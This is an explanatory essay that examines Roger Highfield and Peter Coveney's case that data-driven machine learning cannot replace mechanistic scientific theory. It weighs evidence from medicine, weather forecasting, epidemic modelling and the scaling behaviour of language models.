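# Roger Highfield and Peter Coveney on the Limits of Machine Learning in Science

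## What Highfield and Coveney argue

In machine learning, a programmer picks a flexible mathematical function, and a computer adjusts the numbers inside it until its output matches a set of known examples. The fitted function then predicts new cases. Since 2016, the science writer Roger Highfield and the computational scientist Peter Coveney have argued that this method cannot replace models built on scientific theory, however much data it uses. They argue this most strongly for biology and medicine. They advocate a hybrid of the two approaches, which they call Big AI.

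Highfield is science director of the Science Museum Group in London, and Coveney directs the Centre for Computational Science at University College London. *Virtual You* (2023) is their third book together. Highfield brings a science writer's reach, and Coveney brings the technical examples, many of them from his own laboratory. The introduction to Coveney's *Popper Versus Bacon* describes him as a physical chemist who uses theory and supercomputers to predict the properties of materials. British and European public funders pay for much of his simulation work. He and Highfield ask research funders to move money from gathering data to working out the laws of biology. Laboratories like his stand to gain from that change, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

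### Fitted functions and mechanistic models

An adjustable number in a model is a parameter. To fit a function $f$ to $n$ examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with a known output $y_i$, the computer searches for the parameters $\theta$ that make the total error small, commonly

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(y_i - f(x_i;\theta)\bigr)^2 .$$

Most current AI uses a kind of function called a neural network. Nearly all of a neural network's parameters are weights, which are the strengths of the connections between simple computing units. A network may have hundreds of thousands of weights, or trillions.

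A mechanistic model starts from equations or rules that describe how a system works, so that each parameter stands for something in the world. Take the concentration $C$ of a drug in a patient's blood. The simplest mechanistic model is $dC/dt = -kC$: the drug disappears at a rate proportional to the amount that remains, and $k$ measures how fast the patient's body clears it. A doctor can ask why $k$ is low in this patient, and work out what will happen if the kidneys get worse. A neural network trained on thousands of blood tests might trace the same falling curve just as closely, yet none of its weights would be the clearance rate. (The doctor has to get $k$ from data too. But $k$ has a meaning before anyone fits it.)

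A digital twin is a computer model of one particular object or person, updated with data from it. In medicine, twins of the human heart are the most advanced. Jazmín Aguado-Sierra, a bioengineer at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, made a twin of her own heart by feeding her data into a heart model called Alya Red, as Highfield and Coveney recount in ICT&health's *Virtual You* (2024), an interview about the book. In an essay for TIME, they describe a virtual heart on the Barcelona supercomputer MareNostrum that simulates processes ranging from the movement of charged atoms in and out of cells to the motion of the whole organ. It has 100 million patches of simulated cells, according to McKendrick's *A Virtual You* (2023), which quotes the essay.

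In a heart model of this sort, flows of charged atoms set the voltage of each patch, the voltage spreads to neighbouring patches as a wave, and the wave makes the muscle contract. To test a drug that blocks one of those flows, the modeller reduces that flow and uses the equations to calculate how the heartbeat changes. Coveney and Highfield have this sort of reasoning in mind when they say in the interview that AI "blindly seeks correlations" while simulations rest on an understanding of human biology. They consider even a wrong forecast useful, because the modeller learns from it that some chemistry or physics is missing. They say a twin of a whole person, at every scale, is decades away.

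### How the case developed

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, argued in an essay called *The End of Theory* that the volume of digital data had made the scientific method obsolete, since with enough data, patterns could replace hypotheses and models. Coveney, Highfield and their co-author Edward Dougherty, who works on genomics at Texas A&M University, disputed this in *Big data need big theory too* (2016). They replied that modern science combines observation with reason, and that collecting data without theory is a return to the time before Francis Bacon, who wanted reason to guide experiment. One of their examples is the Higgs boson. Physicists at CERN needed petabytes of data to find the particle, but theory prompted and guided the search.

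Coveney and Highfield's next paper, *When We Can Trust Computers (and When We Can't)* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), calls machine-learning programs "glorified curve-fitting systems" but extends the criticism to simulation. Coveney and two collaborators had found that rounding numbers in digital computers produced errors of up to 20 per cent in the computed behaviour of a very simple chaotic system. So Coveney and Highfield do not hold that a model deserves trust just because it includes physics.

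*Virtual You*, which has a chapter on Big AI, followed in 2023. Coveney and Highfield's criticism then became sharper. In *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Made More Scientific* (2024), they called the current generation of AI "in many respects not even scientific". In *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* (2026), they extended this criticism to large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots, while granting that AI had made genuine breakthroughs, such as predicting protein structures.

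### The argument

The two nowhere set out their case as a formal proof. What follows is a reconstruction from the papers.

1. Machine learning fits curves to data, with parameters that mean nothing physically.
2. A good fit cannot by itself separate real correlations from accidental ones.
3. Fitted curves fail outside the range of the data and, in complex systems, sometimes inside it.
4. Nobody can properly bound the errors of such models, or tell which parameters to change to reduce them.
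5. Medicine needs actionable predictions, meaning predictions timely and reliable enough, with known error, to base a decision on.

Therefore data-driven models cannot replace theory.

Coveney and Highfield trace several of the other faults back to meaningless parameters. Their worked example in the 2024 paper is from molecular simulation. To compute how atoms move, a chemist needs an interaction potential, a formula that gives the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. A physics-based potential has terms that chemists can interpret and perhaps a few hundred to a few thousand parameters. Coveney's group found that typically only 10 to 20 of these significantly influence the results, so a chemist who wants a better answer knows which parameters to examine. A machine-learned potential replaces the formula with a neural network that has hundreds of thousands of weights. This spares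 the chemist some tedious work, but no single weight corresponds to a bond or a charge.

Coveney had encountered the problem in the 1990s, when he used neural networks to predict how long cement slurries would take to thicken, based on infrared spectra of the dry powder. The method became a commercial product. But Coveney and colleagues wrote that it did not help anyone understand why a slurry thickens, and so gave them no insight for designing new materials. The example supports only half of Highfield and Coveney's case. It shows that a model can predict without explaining, but also that a purely data-driven model can work well enough for customers to pay for it.

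A network as a whole may capture something real even if no single weight means anything, just as a photograph can have meaning though no single pixel does. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network has picked up some of the structure of its subject, and the answer may well differ from one network to the next. The lack of meaning in the parameters is a reason to expect accidental correlations, failures on unfamiliar cases and errors of unknown size, but it does not prove that they will occur.

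Highfield and Coveney argue that a model used in medicine has to make actionable predictions. In the strict sense used in the 2016 paper, a prediction is actionable if it arrives while there is still time to change what happens, for example by choosing which antimicrobial drug to give for a severe infection or how to approach a risky operation. The 2026 paper adds that an AI prediction is actionable if and only if it passes the checks that engineers apply to their simulations, so that the doctor knows how far off the answer could be.

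Coveney also objects to the evidence doctors now rely on. In Columbia Engineering's *How digital twins may enable personalised health treatment*, he compares much of medicine to steering a car by the rear-view mirror, because doctors judge a patient by similar patients in the past. In The National's *Doctor AI, your digital twin* (2023), he says a twin would let doctors treat that patient instead of "a statistical inference of lots of others". The 2016 paper compares using average drug responses to forecasting tomorrow's weather by averaging past records for the date.

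The comparison as it stands is unfair to machine learning, because a fitted model can use this patient's age, genes and blood tests to make a prediction, rather than return the average of a thousand patients. The 2016 paper also makes the stronger objection that each extra measurement multiplies the possible combinations, so that soon hardly anyone in the data closely resembles the patient. If its equations are right, a mechanistic model can need fewer patients, because the equations already describe how the measurements are related.

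Coveney and Highfield go further in the 2020 paper, where they say that drug regulators require a mechanistic explanation as well as a prediction. This claim is too strong. Regulators have long approved drugs whose workings nobody fully understood, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, because trials showed that they helped. To act, a doctor needs a known error rate, which can come from a mechanism or from a large, well-run trial.

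Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if models built on theory meet the medical standard. If they fail it too, the argument shows only that medicine has no adequate model of either kind. The premise about actionable predictions has less force outside medicine, so the case there relies on another idea found in all the papers, that science aims at understanding and a fitted curve provides none. A reader who cares only about correct predictions can accept that idea and keep using the curve.

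### Big AI

The remedy is to put theory inside the machine learning. The 2026 paper asks for models that respect conservation laws, which state that some quantity such as energy or mass stays constant, and symmetries, which are changes that should make no difference to the answer, such as rotating a molecule. One common way to do this is to add a penalty to the error that the computer minimises:

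$$\sum_{i} \bigl(y_i - f(x_i;\theta)\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} r_j(\theta)^2 .$$

Here $r_j$ measures how badly the network's output violates a known equation at test point $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily violations are penalized. The network then has to fit the data and approximately satisfy the equation. A stricter method is to design the network so that it cannot violate a physical rule. For example, if it receives only the distances between atoms, rotating the molecule cannot change its output. Coveney and Highfield also want Big AI to inherit verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ), the routine engineers use to check a model and put error bars on its output. Ideally, they want every parameter to map to a physical quantity or process.

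The working examples follow this ideal only loosely. *Digital twins and Big AI* (2025), by Coveney, Highfield and colleagues, describes heart-safety tests in which researchers train a network on three-dimensional simulations of how drugs act on virtual hearts. The trained network gives an answer much faster than the simulation would. The paper also describes a loop for designing drugs, in which a generative model proposes molecules, a physics-based model scores how strongly each might bind to a target protein, and the scores guide the next batch. Both methods seem sensible, but the weights in the heart network don't necessarily have any more physical meaning than those in any other network. The network is fitted to the output of a trusted simulation, so it can be no more accurate about real hearts than that simulation is.

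The 2026 paper rates the hybrids above pure AI on interpretability, mechanistic insight, handling of uncertainty and data efficiency, but below it on scalability. These ratings are the authors' judgements. They cite some supporting results, for instance from fluid dynamics, but list systematic comparison as future work. The paper's roadmap for the next one to three years includes common VVUQ protocols and benchmarks that compare physics-informed models with purely data-driven ones in several fields. Quantum-inspired methods and hybrid analogue computers come after that, and the last items, up to 15 years out, include a theory of human-level AI grounded in physical law.

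Coveney and Highfield concede that physics-informed models need well-understood governing equations and may struggle in fields that lack them, such as economics and social systems. Much of biology also fits this description, though they don't name it. In 2016 Coveney and colleagues wrote that the life sciences have few universal laws, if any, and called evolutionary theory a form of "pre-Galilean rationalism" because it mostly explains events after the fact. The heart is a favourable case, since researchers know a good deal about its electricity and mechanics. Where the equations are missing, there is little theory to build into Big AI, and biologists are most tempted to use machine learning in these same areas.

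### A strong claim and a weak one

These texts make a strong claim, that AI cannot replace theory, and a weaker one, that the two work better together. The titles and the sharper phrases convey the strong claim. The weaker one appears in the 2024 paper, which describes the strengths and weaknesses of machine learning and physics-based methods as "complementary", and in the 2026 paper, where the goal is "not to replace either physics or ML".

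Neither claim implies the other. Theory might be irreplaceable in a field and still add nothing when someone builds it into a network that already has plenty of data. Or a purely data-driven model might be good enough to use on its own, and a hybrid might still be better. A single data-driven model that met the medical standard without help from theory would count heavily against the strong claim, at least for that task. The weak claim has to be tested field by field, through direct comparisons of the kind requested in the roadmap.

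In the strong claim, "AI" means a model fitted to data and used in place of a theory. Whether an AI system could itself come up with a good theory is a separate question. The 2016 paper makes light of the idea, quoting Dougherty's doubt that data mining could ever have produced general relativity. Ten years later, Coveney and Highfield still call it speculative that an algorithm might infer the universe's rules from pure data. The five premises don't rule this out, and if it happened, the result would be more theory.

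## Correlation, mechanism and extrapolation

Two of Highfield and Coveney's premises are that a good fit does not by itself show that a correlation is real rather than accidental, and that a fitted curve can fail on cases unlike the data it was fitted to. Testing the first premise requires some idea of what makes a correlation real, and the authors have changed their wording on this over the years.

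### Causes, mechanisms and interventions

Coveney and colleagues wrote in 2016 that "Causality is not part of science", so their objection to machine learning differs from the common complaint that it finds correlations and misses causes. They took this position from Galileo, who described mathematically how falling bodies accelerate without guessing why, and from Newton, who gave a formula for gravity without proposing a cause. By their standard, a theory needs a mathematical model, precise links between its terms and measurements, correct predictions of future data, and a statistical analysis to back them up. So when they object that machine learning ignores the structure of a system, they are asking for equations that describe how the system behaves.

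Coveney did not stick to this. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, called a correlation true if it signals a causal connection, and the roadmap that Coveney and Highfield published in 2026 includes work on causal inference.

In the sense useful to a doctor, $X$ causes $Y$ if intervening to change $X$ also changes $Y$. Statisticians write $P(Y \mid X=x)$ for the probability of $Y$ among cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ for its probability if somebody sets $X$ to $x$. Storms are more likely when a barometer reads low, but pushing the needle down doesn't change the weather, so the two probabilities differ.

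Causation in this sense can exist without a known mechanism, as the lithium trials showed. An equation can describe a system exactly without showing which variable causes which, as the gas law $PV=nRT$ does for pressure, volume and temperature. A good mechanistic model can usually also be used to predict the effects of an intervention, as in the drug tests on virtual hearts.

Coveney's cement network from the 1990s could use a powder's infrared spectrum to warn an engineer that a batch would thicken too soon. But the spectrum is an effect of the powder's composition, and a chemist who wants a cement that thickens more slowly has to change the composition. The network could not show which change to make or whether its correlations would still hold afterward.

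However, a fitted model can guide interventions without a mechanism if it learned from interventions, as in an example from the 2016 paper. A team trained an algorithm on about 4,000 attempts to grow crystals of compounds called vanadium selenites, including the failures that chemists rarely publish. The algorithm then chose reaction conditions more reliably than the researchers did. Coveney and colleagues fairly object that its reasoning is unclear, but its inputs were variables that chemists can set, and its data came from experiments in which chemists had set them.

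### How many correlations are accidents?

Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 unrelated quantities in each of 100 patients. The quantities form $1000 \times 999/2 = 499{,}500$ pairs. A pair passes the usual 5% significance test if chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong less than 5% of the time. About 25,000 pairs will therefore pass even though the quantities are unrelated. *Caveat emptor* (2019), a paper on big data in human development, also warns about testing many hypotheses on one dataset.

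Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, make a more radical argument using Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before some pattern becomes unavoidable. For example, the string 01100110 contains no three equal digits at equal spacing. But adding a 0 puts 0s at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts 1s at positions 3, 6 and 9. Every one of the 512 nine-digit strings of 0s and 1s contains such a pattern. Long enough strings must contain longer patterns, and similar theorems cover relationships among many variables. These results hold for data from any source, including coin tosses.

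They then define a correlation as spurious if it appears in randomly generated data, and show that nearly all long strings are random, meaning that no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The fraction of $n$-digit strings that a computer can compress by $\alpha n$ digits or more is below $2^{-\alpha n}$. Fewer than one in $10^{30}$ strings of 1,000 digits can be compressed by a tenth or more. They conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious. Coveney and Highfield rely on this result in 2026 when they write that adding data lowers the ratio of signal to noise.

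The theorems are sound, but they prove less than Coveney and Highfield need. Counting strings treats every possible database as equally likely, whereas real data come from processes with a lot of regularity. The guaranteed patterns are also small for the size of the data. Guaranteeing three equally spaced identical digits takes a string of nine, but guaranteeing six takes 1,132. An analyst who found six equally spaced 1s among a thousand digits would be unlikely to take them for a law. Longo concedes in his informal version of the argument, *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), that the required size is "huge".

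Researchers can also count the forced patterns and allow for them. In *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, Pawliuk and Waddell (2017) took the 1984 voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, classed each pair of members as similar or dissimilar, and counted the groups of three in which all three pairs fell in the same class. With 435 members, at least 24.8% of the groups must fit this pattern, however the members vote. The actual share was higher at every similarity threshold they tried, though at one it was only 27.1%.

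Statisticians have more ordinary remedies. One is to test the researcher's 25,000 correlations again on new patients and keep only those that pass with the same sign, which leaves about 620. Repeating the test on a third group of patients leaves about 16. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each pair then has to meet a threshold of about one in ten million, which keeps the chance that even one accidental correlation passes below 5%. Weak but real correlations fail as well.

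"More data" is also ambiguous. It can mean more patients or more measurements on each patient, which have opposite effects on accidental correlations. The correlation between unrelated quantities in a sample of $n$ patients is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 patients, an accidental correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 patients, 0.02 is enough, but a correlation that weak will not mislead many people. Extra measurements create more pairs to compare, and so more accidental correlations. The claim that data drown the signal therefore fits databases that add measurements per patient, but fits poorly those that only add patients.

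Some misleading correlations survive all these checks. Trends produce some of them. According to *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), strong chance correlations are exponentially unlikely between complicated series but common between simple ones, such as steady rises. Two quantities that both rose for twenty years will correlate strongly, and testing the correlation on a random selection of held-back years will not reveal that it is accidental. Common causes produce other misleading correlations. Hospital patients on oxygen die more often than other patients because doctors give oxygen to the very ill. The correlation will hold in new patients too, but withholding oxygen because of it would kill people.

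The third problem is that the world changes. Google Flu Trends estimated how many Americans had flu from what they typed into Google. Coveney and colleagues mention its overestimate of peak flu levels as a warning about extrapolation. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues recounted in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that Google's engineers had searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. They had to throw out terms about high school basketball, which has the same season as flu. The model did well on data they had held back, but then overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13 it predicted about twice the official proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness. News coverage and changes to Google's search engine had probably altered what people typed.

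So the model failed despite passing a held-out test. The engineers had tested it on newer data than they fitted it to, but those data ended in 2008, and no test can catch a change that comes later. Lazer and colleagues proposed combining the search data with official figures a few weeks old and refitting the model regularly. This worked much better, even though it involved no theory of how flu spreads.

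### Slopes, fractals and golf courses

Interpolation, which means predicting within the range of the training cases, is not always safer than extrapolation. In 2016 Coveney and colleagues drew three landscapes to show when it is and when it isn't. In each, position on the ground represents two input variables, and height represents the property a model has to predict. The first is a smooth slope, where a curve fitted to a modest number of measurements can fill the gaps. The second is a fractal surface, rough at every scale, so a point between two measurements may be far higher or lower than both. The third is almost flat except for a few sharp features, like a golf course with holes.

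On a 50-hectare golf course with 18 holes, each 10.8 centimetres wide, only about one random height measurement in three million would land in a hole. A curve fitted to a few thousand measurements would have a tiny average error but would almost certainly miss the holes. Coveney and colleagues think drug discovery is most like the fractal, because a tiny change to a molecule can change its potency dramatically.

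Real problems have many more than two variables, so they need far more data. Measuring at ten values of each variable takes 100 points for two variables and ten billion for ten. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, apply the same reasoning to forecasting from precedent. In this method, the forecaster finds a past day that resembles today and predicts that tomorrow will resemble the day that followed it. If a system has $D$ independent variables and the match must be within a fraction $\varepsilon$ on each, the wait for a match is of the order of $\varepsilon^{-D}$. For ten variables and 5% precision, that is $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion days, twice the age of the universe.

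Succi, Coveney's co-author in 2018, has since become more optimistic. In *A new kind of science*, Hansen and Succi (2026) point out that most of such a vast space is empty. The states that occur fill a much smaller region, with far fewer effective dimensions, and machine learning is good at finding it. They say that large language models with nearly a trillion weights find solutions in regions of about 40 dimensions. This reply is good but incomplete, because a grid with ten points along each of 40 dimensions would still need $10^{40}$ measurements. The successes must therefore also depend on the landscape being fairly smooth, and nobody can tell from the data alone that the landscape has no holes between the measurements.

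### A network trained on orbits

In the 17th century, Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further on examples of the true gravitational force, but it predicted the force poorly in other cases. A program that searches for a formula to match these predictions produced a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto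 \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which omits the distance between the bodies. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a crude method that averages the two most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law all five times.

Coveney and Highfield cite this as evidence that such networks predict without understanding. They add that the network could have found the law by taking the second derivative of the trajectories, which gives the acceleration.

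Sometimes the data do not contain the answer. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) compare gravity, which weakens with the square of distance, with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. In units where both laws give an acceleration of 1 at distance 1, a planet started there at the right speed follows the same circular orbit under either law, so even a perfect and endless recording could not reveal which one is at work. An intervention could, because a planet released from rest at distance 2 accelerates at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring-like force. This ambiguity does not explain the failure of the network of Vafa and colleagues, which was trained on orbits of many sizes and shapes.

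*LLM-IDEA* (2026) includes a check of DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark that grades AI models on predicting motion in invented worlds and on explaining it. In two of the worlds, the rival laws were impossible to tell apart, and all 15 results with accurate predictions failed on explanation. In worlds where the laws could be told apart, 5 of the 9 accurate results failed. Missing information thus explains part of the gap between predicting and explaining, but not all of it, and these numbers are small.

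*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), the most direct reply to the orbit study, attributes the network's failure to its inductive bias, meaning what a model's design makes easy for it to learn. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and nothing in the design marked bin 3,000 as a neighbour of bin 3,001, so the network had to learn the layout of space from scratch and learned it badly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added some noise to the inputs during training, and gave the network only the last two positions. They could then read the force off its internal activity almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect. When they gave the network 100 past positions, they could recover the force less exactly, at about 0.9, but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. This Keplerian version also predicted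 the orbits better than the Newtonian one did.

This weakens the idea that neural networks can only fit curves, since one design choice decided whether the network learned the force or the ellipse. But Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs no more. They also had to know what force is to look for it, and they only speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar orbits. Building a small piece of theory into the design is close to what Coveney and Highfield recommend as Big AI. The other result gives their opponents some support, because the network did better without this built-in theory when accurate prediction was the only goal.

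### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the hardest test of Highfield and Coveney's argument, because they chose the example. In 2016 Coveney and colleagues argued that models that solve the equations of fluid flow are far better than averages of past records. Forecasters now use models trained on past records, though these models don't average them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run one such model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. At the launch, the Centre reported that AIFS beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

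A network of this kind takes the recent state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, feeds the prediction back in and repeats. The calculation by Hosni and Vulpiani does not rule this out, because the network doesn't need the whole atmosphere to return to an earlier state. Fronts and storms behave similarly across many places and days, so each day of records supplies thousands of local examples.

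In 2026 Coveney and Highfield called claims that AI outperforms conventional forecasts "contentious", and wrote that it does less well than physics-based models, particularly where chaos matters over short times. They see speed as its main advantage. Their general verdict is out of date, because learned models often do better on routine scores, but their specific criticisms are stronger.

The butterfly effect is the rapid growth of tiny errors that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) made minute changes to the starting conditions of a learned model. The resulting differences grow very fast at first in a physics-based model but did not in the learned one, which would wrongly suggest that the weather is predictable without limit. When the changes were as large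 as the errors in today's measurements, however, the learned model behaved much like the physics-based ones. The fault therefore matters a great deal to scientists who study the limits of forecasting, but much less to people who use everyday forecasts.

Another criticism concerns events outside the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. The retrained model forecast everyday weather as well as before, but it could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

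Learned models show the same weakness when real weather breaks records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared several leading learned models with the European Centre's physics-based forecast. The physics-based forecast had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly every range. The learned models tended to predict too few records and to make them too mild, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. This is the best evidence for the premise about extrapolation, and it concerns the days when forecasts can save the most lives.

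Physics also contributes to the learned models' successes. Most of these models train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with short runs of a physics-based model to fill the gaps between weather stations, balloons and satellites. Each new forecast usually starts from a similar blend, made with current observations. So theory helped make the data, even though the trained network contains no equations of fluid flow. But because observations continually correct the reanalysis, a network trained on it can make better forecasts than the physics-based model that helped produce it.

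Coveney and Highfield point to NowcastNet, a hybrid that forecasts rain over the next few hours using a neural network with a built-in equation for how rain moves. They say it beats traditional numerical models. A comparison with purely data-driven networks is more relevant to the claim that theory and machine learning work better together. Zhang, Long and colleagues, who developed NowcastNet, made such a comparison in *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (2023). They had 62 Chinese meteorologists judge its forecasts against those of leading rivals, some of them purely data-driven, and the meteorologists ranked NowcastNet first in 71% of cases.

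## Black boxes and the measurement of uncertainty

Weather forecasters compare each forecast with the weather that follows, so they know roughly how wrong a learned model tends to be, even though its weights have no meaning. Highfield and Coveney's fourth premise is that nobody can properly bound the errors of such models or tell which parameters to change to reduce them. They often call neural networks black boxes, which conflates three complaints.

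One complaint is that the workings are opaque. Anyone with a copy of a network can list every multiplication it performs, but that doesn't explain why the network classed one scan as cancerous and another as healthy. Coveney and Highfield mention partial remedies, such as building simpler models that people can follow, or rerunning a model with some inputs changed to see which ones matter. Another complaint is that the parameters have no physical meaning, so an expert cannot use subject knowledge to correct them. The last is that the size of the error is unknown.

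A model can have one of these faults without the others. Few people who use a home pregnancy test know how it works, but its manufacturer can measure how often it is wrong. A simulation can have readable equations and meaningful parameters and still be wrong by an unknown amount, which is the fault that matters most to a doctor.

A simple test can measure the error of an opaque model. Suppose a network predicts blood pressure, and its makers test it on 1,000 patients left out of the training data. If 900 of the predictions fall within 8 units of the true value, the makers can attach "plus or minus 8" to the next prediction and expect to be right about 90% of the time. Statisticians call the exact version of this method conformal prediction. It works for any model, but only if new patients resemble the 1,000. The 90% is also an average, so the network may do much worse for some group of patients.

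Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, regard predicting held-out parts of the same dataset as closer to memorization than to learning. That goes too far, since a network that had only memorized its training cases would do badly on new ones. But they are right that doing well on this test doesn't ensure that a model will work for patients from a different hospital or country.

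### An audit of an epidemic model

Engineers check their simulations through verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). Verification tests whether the computer is solving the equations correctly, and validation tests whether they are the right equations for the real system. Uncertainty quantification works out how much the answer could change given what the modellers don't know exactly. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026) explains VVUQ by describing how Coveney, Wouter Edeling of the Dutch research institute CWI, and colleagues audited CovidSim.

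Neil Ferguson and his team at Imperial College London developed CovidSim, a model in which virtual people meet and infect one another at home, school and work. The British government relied partly on CovidSim when it moved towards lockdown in March 2020. The auditors first tried to reproduce the published results. They matched them exactly on one cloud-computing service but failed to on a Linux machine, and they did most of their work on a newer version of the code.

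They then counted the inputs and found 940. Coveney told Highfield that Ferguson had not known how many there were. Many, such as settings for vaccines that did not yet exist, played no part. With advice from the Imperial team, the auditors picked 60 to examine and gave each a range of plausible values instead of a single number.

Exploratory rounds left 19 inputs that dominated the predictions. Testing every combination of even three values for each would have taken more than a billion runs, so the team's program started with one value per input and added more only where this changed the result. The team ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

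To rank the inputs, they split up the variance of the predicted deaths, which measures how widely the runs spread. The share of input $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{V},$$

where $V$ is the total variance and $V_i$ is the part that comes from varying that input alone. Three inputs accounted for about half the variance in one scenario and two thirds in the other. They were the latent period, during which an infected person cannot yet infect others, the assumed effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before suspected cases isolate.

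In the first scenario, the inputs had a typical spread of about 20% of their average values, and the predicted deaths had a spread of about 61%, so the model amplified the uncertainty threefold. The average prediction was almost double the single figure in Imperial's original report, and a few outcomes were five or six times that figure. Even these wide ranges matched Britain's recorded deaths poorly in both scenarios. (Ferguson's team had never claimed that their settings would match later death counts. Their main message was that the country would need several measures at once.)

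A mechanistic model can mislead even with error bars. The audit's error bars covered uncertainty in the inputs, but not a process missing from the model or a wrong choice of scenario, such as assuming that an epidemic started later than it did.

The audit identified quantities that people can investigate. Epidemiologists can measure the latent period in patients, and officials can find out how quickly suspected cases isolate. Coveney and Highfield say this is impossible for a neural network, because even if researchers identify the weights behind most of the uncertainty, they don't know how to adjust them. They also say that VVUQ reveals "precisely" how to improve a physics-based model, but the CovidSim audit does not support this. Better values for the three main inputs would have narrowed the range of predictions, but that range might have centred on the wrong number of deaths.

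Rounding errors in digital arithmetic can make even a correctly programmed simulation go wrong. Coveney and his collaborators found such errors in the generalised Bernoulli map, a rule that repeatedly multiplies a number by a constant and keeps only the fractional part. Coveney and Highfield warn that similar errors may affect simulations of any chaotic system, as well as networks trained on those simulations.

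### The scaling wall

Coveney and Succi's main argument is that language models cannot become reliable enough for science by getting bigger. They start from measurements that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. As a language model grows, its error falls roughly as

$$\varepsilon \propto N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computing. Cutting the error by a factor $k$ therefore takes $k^{1/\alpha}$ times the resources. The measured exponents ran from 0.05 for computing to 0.095 for data, and Coveney and Succi use 0.1 to be generous. They compare this with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging random samples and has an exponent of 0.5.

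| Exponent | Where it applies | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Monte Carlo simulation | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 | Language models, generous figure | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.05 | Language models, computing only | about 1 million times | $10^{20}$ times |

Strictly, a wall would be a point beyond which more resources make the error grow. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that language models have not reached one, so the "wall" in their title refers to error that falls very slowly as resources increase.

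Coveney and Succi also propose a reason for the slope. A network's nonlinear steps turn inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs that don't. In complex systems such outputs often have fat tails, which means extreme values are fairly common and averages settle slowly. If the tails make the relevant spread 100 times wider, a researcher needs $100^2$, or 10,000, times as many samples for the same accuracy. They add that the accidental correlations described by Calude and Longo make the problem worse. But they concede that an output can depart from the bell curve without having fat tails, and present their explanation as a plausible scenario.

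Coveney and Succi themselves raise a more serious difficulty with their argument. The "error" in the 2020 study is the training loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Only one word is clearly right after "The capital of France is", but dozens would do after "She opened the", so no model can bring the loss to zero. They therefore call the loss a "pseudo-metric" and note that small mistakes about the next word often don't matter. They also leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

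In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply to critics who pressed the point about loss. Some researchers describe the loss as $L = L_0 + A/N^{\alpha}$, where $L_0$ is a floor that remains however large $N$ becomes. This gives an exponent of about 1/3, so halving the part above the floor takes 8 times the resources instead of 1,024. Succi and colleagues answer that the floor dominates in large models, so the total loss still falls very slowly. For example, if the floor is 0.100 and the part above it is 0.009, 8 times the resources would halve the second part but lower the total by only 4%.

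Their arithmetic is right, but the argument still fails. Much of the floor presumably comes from the unpredictability of language itself, and it isn't a mistake for a model to fail to predict a word that nobody could have predicted.

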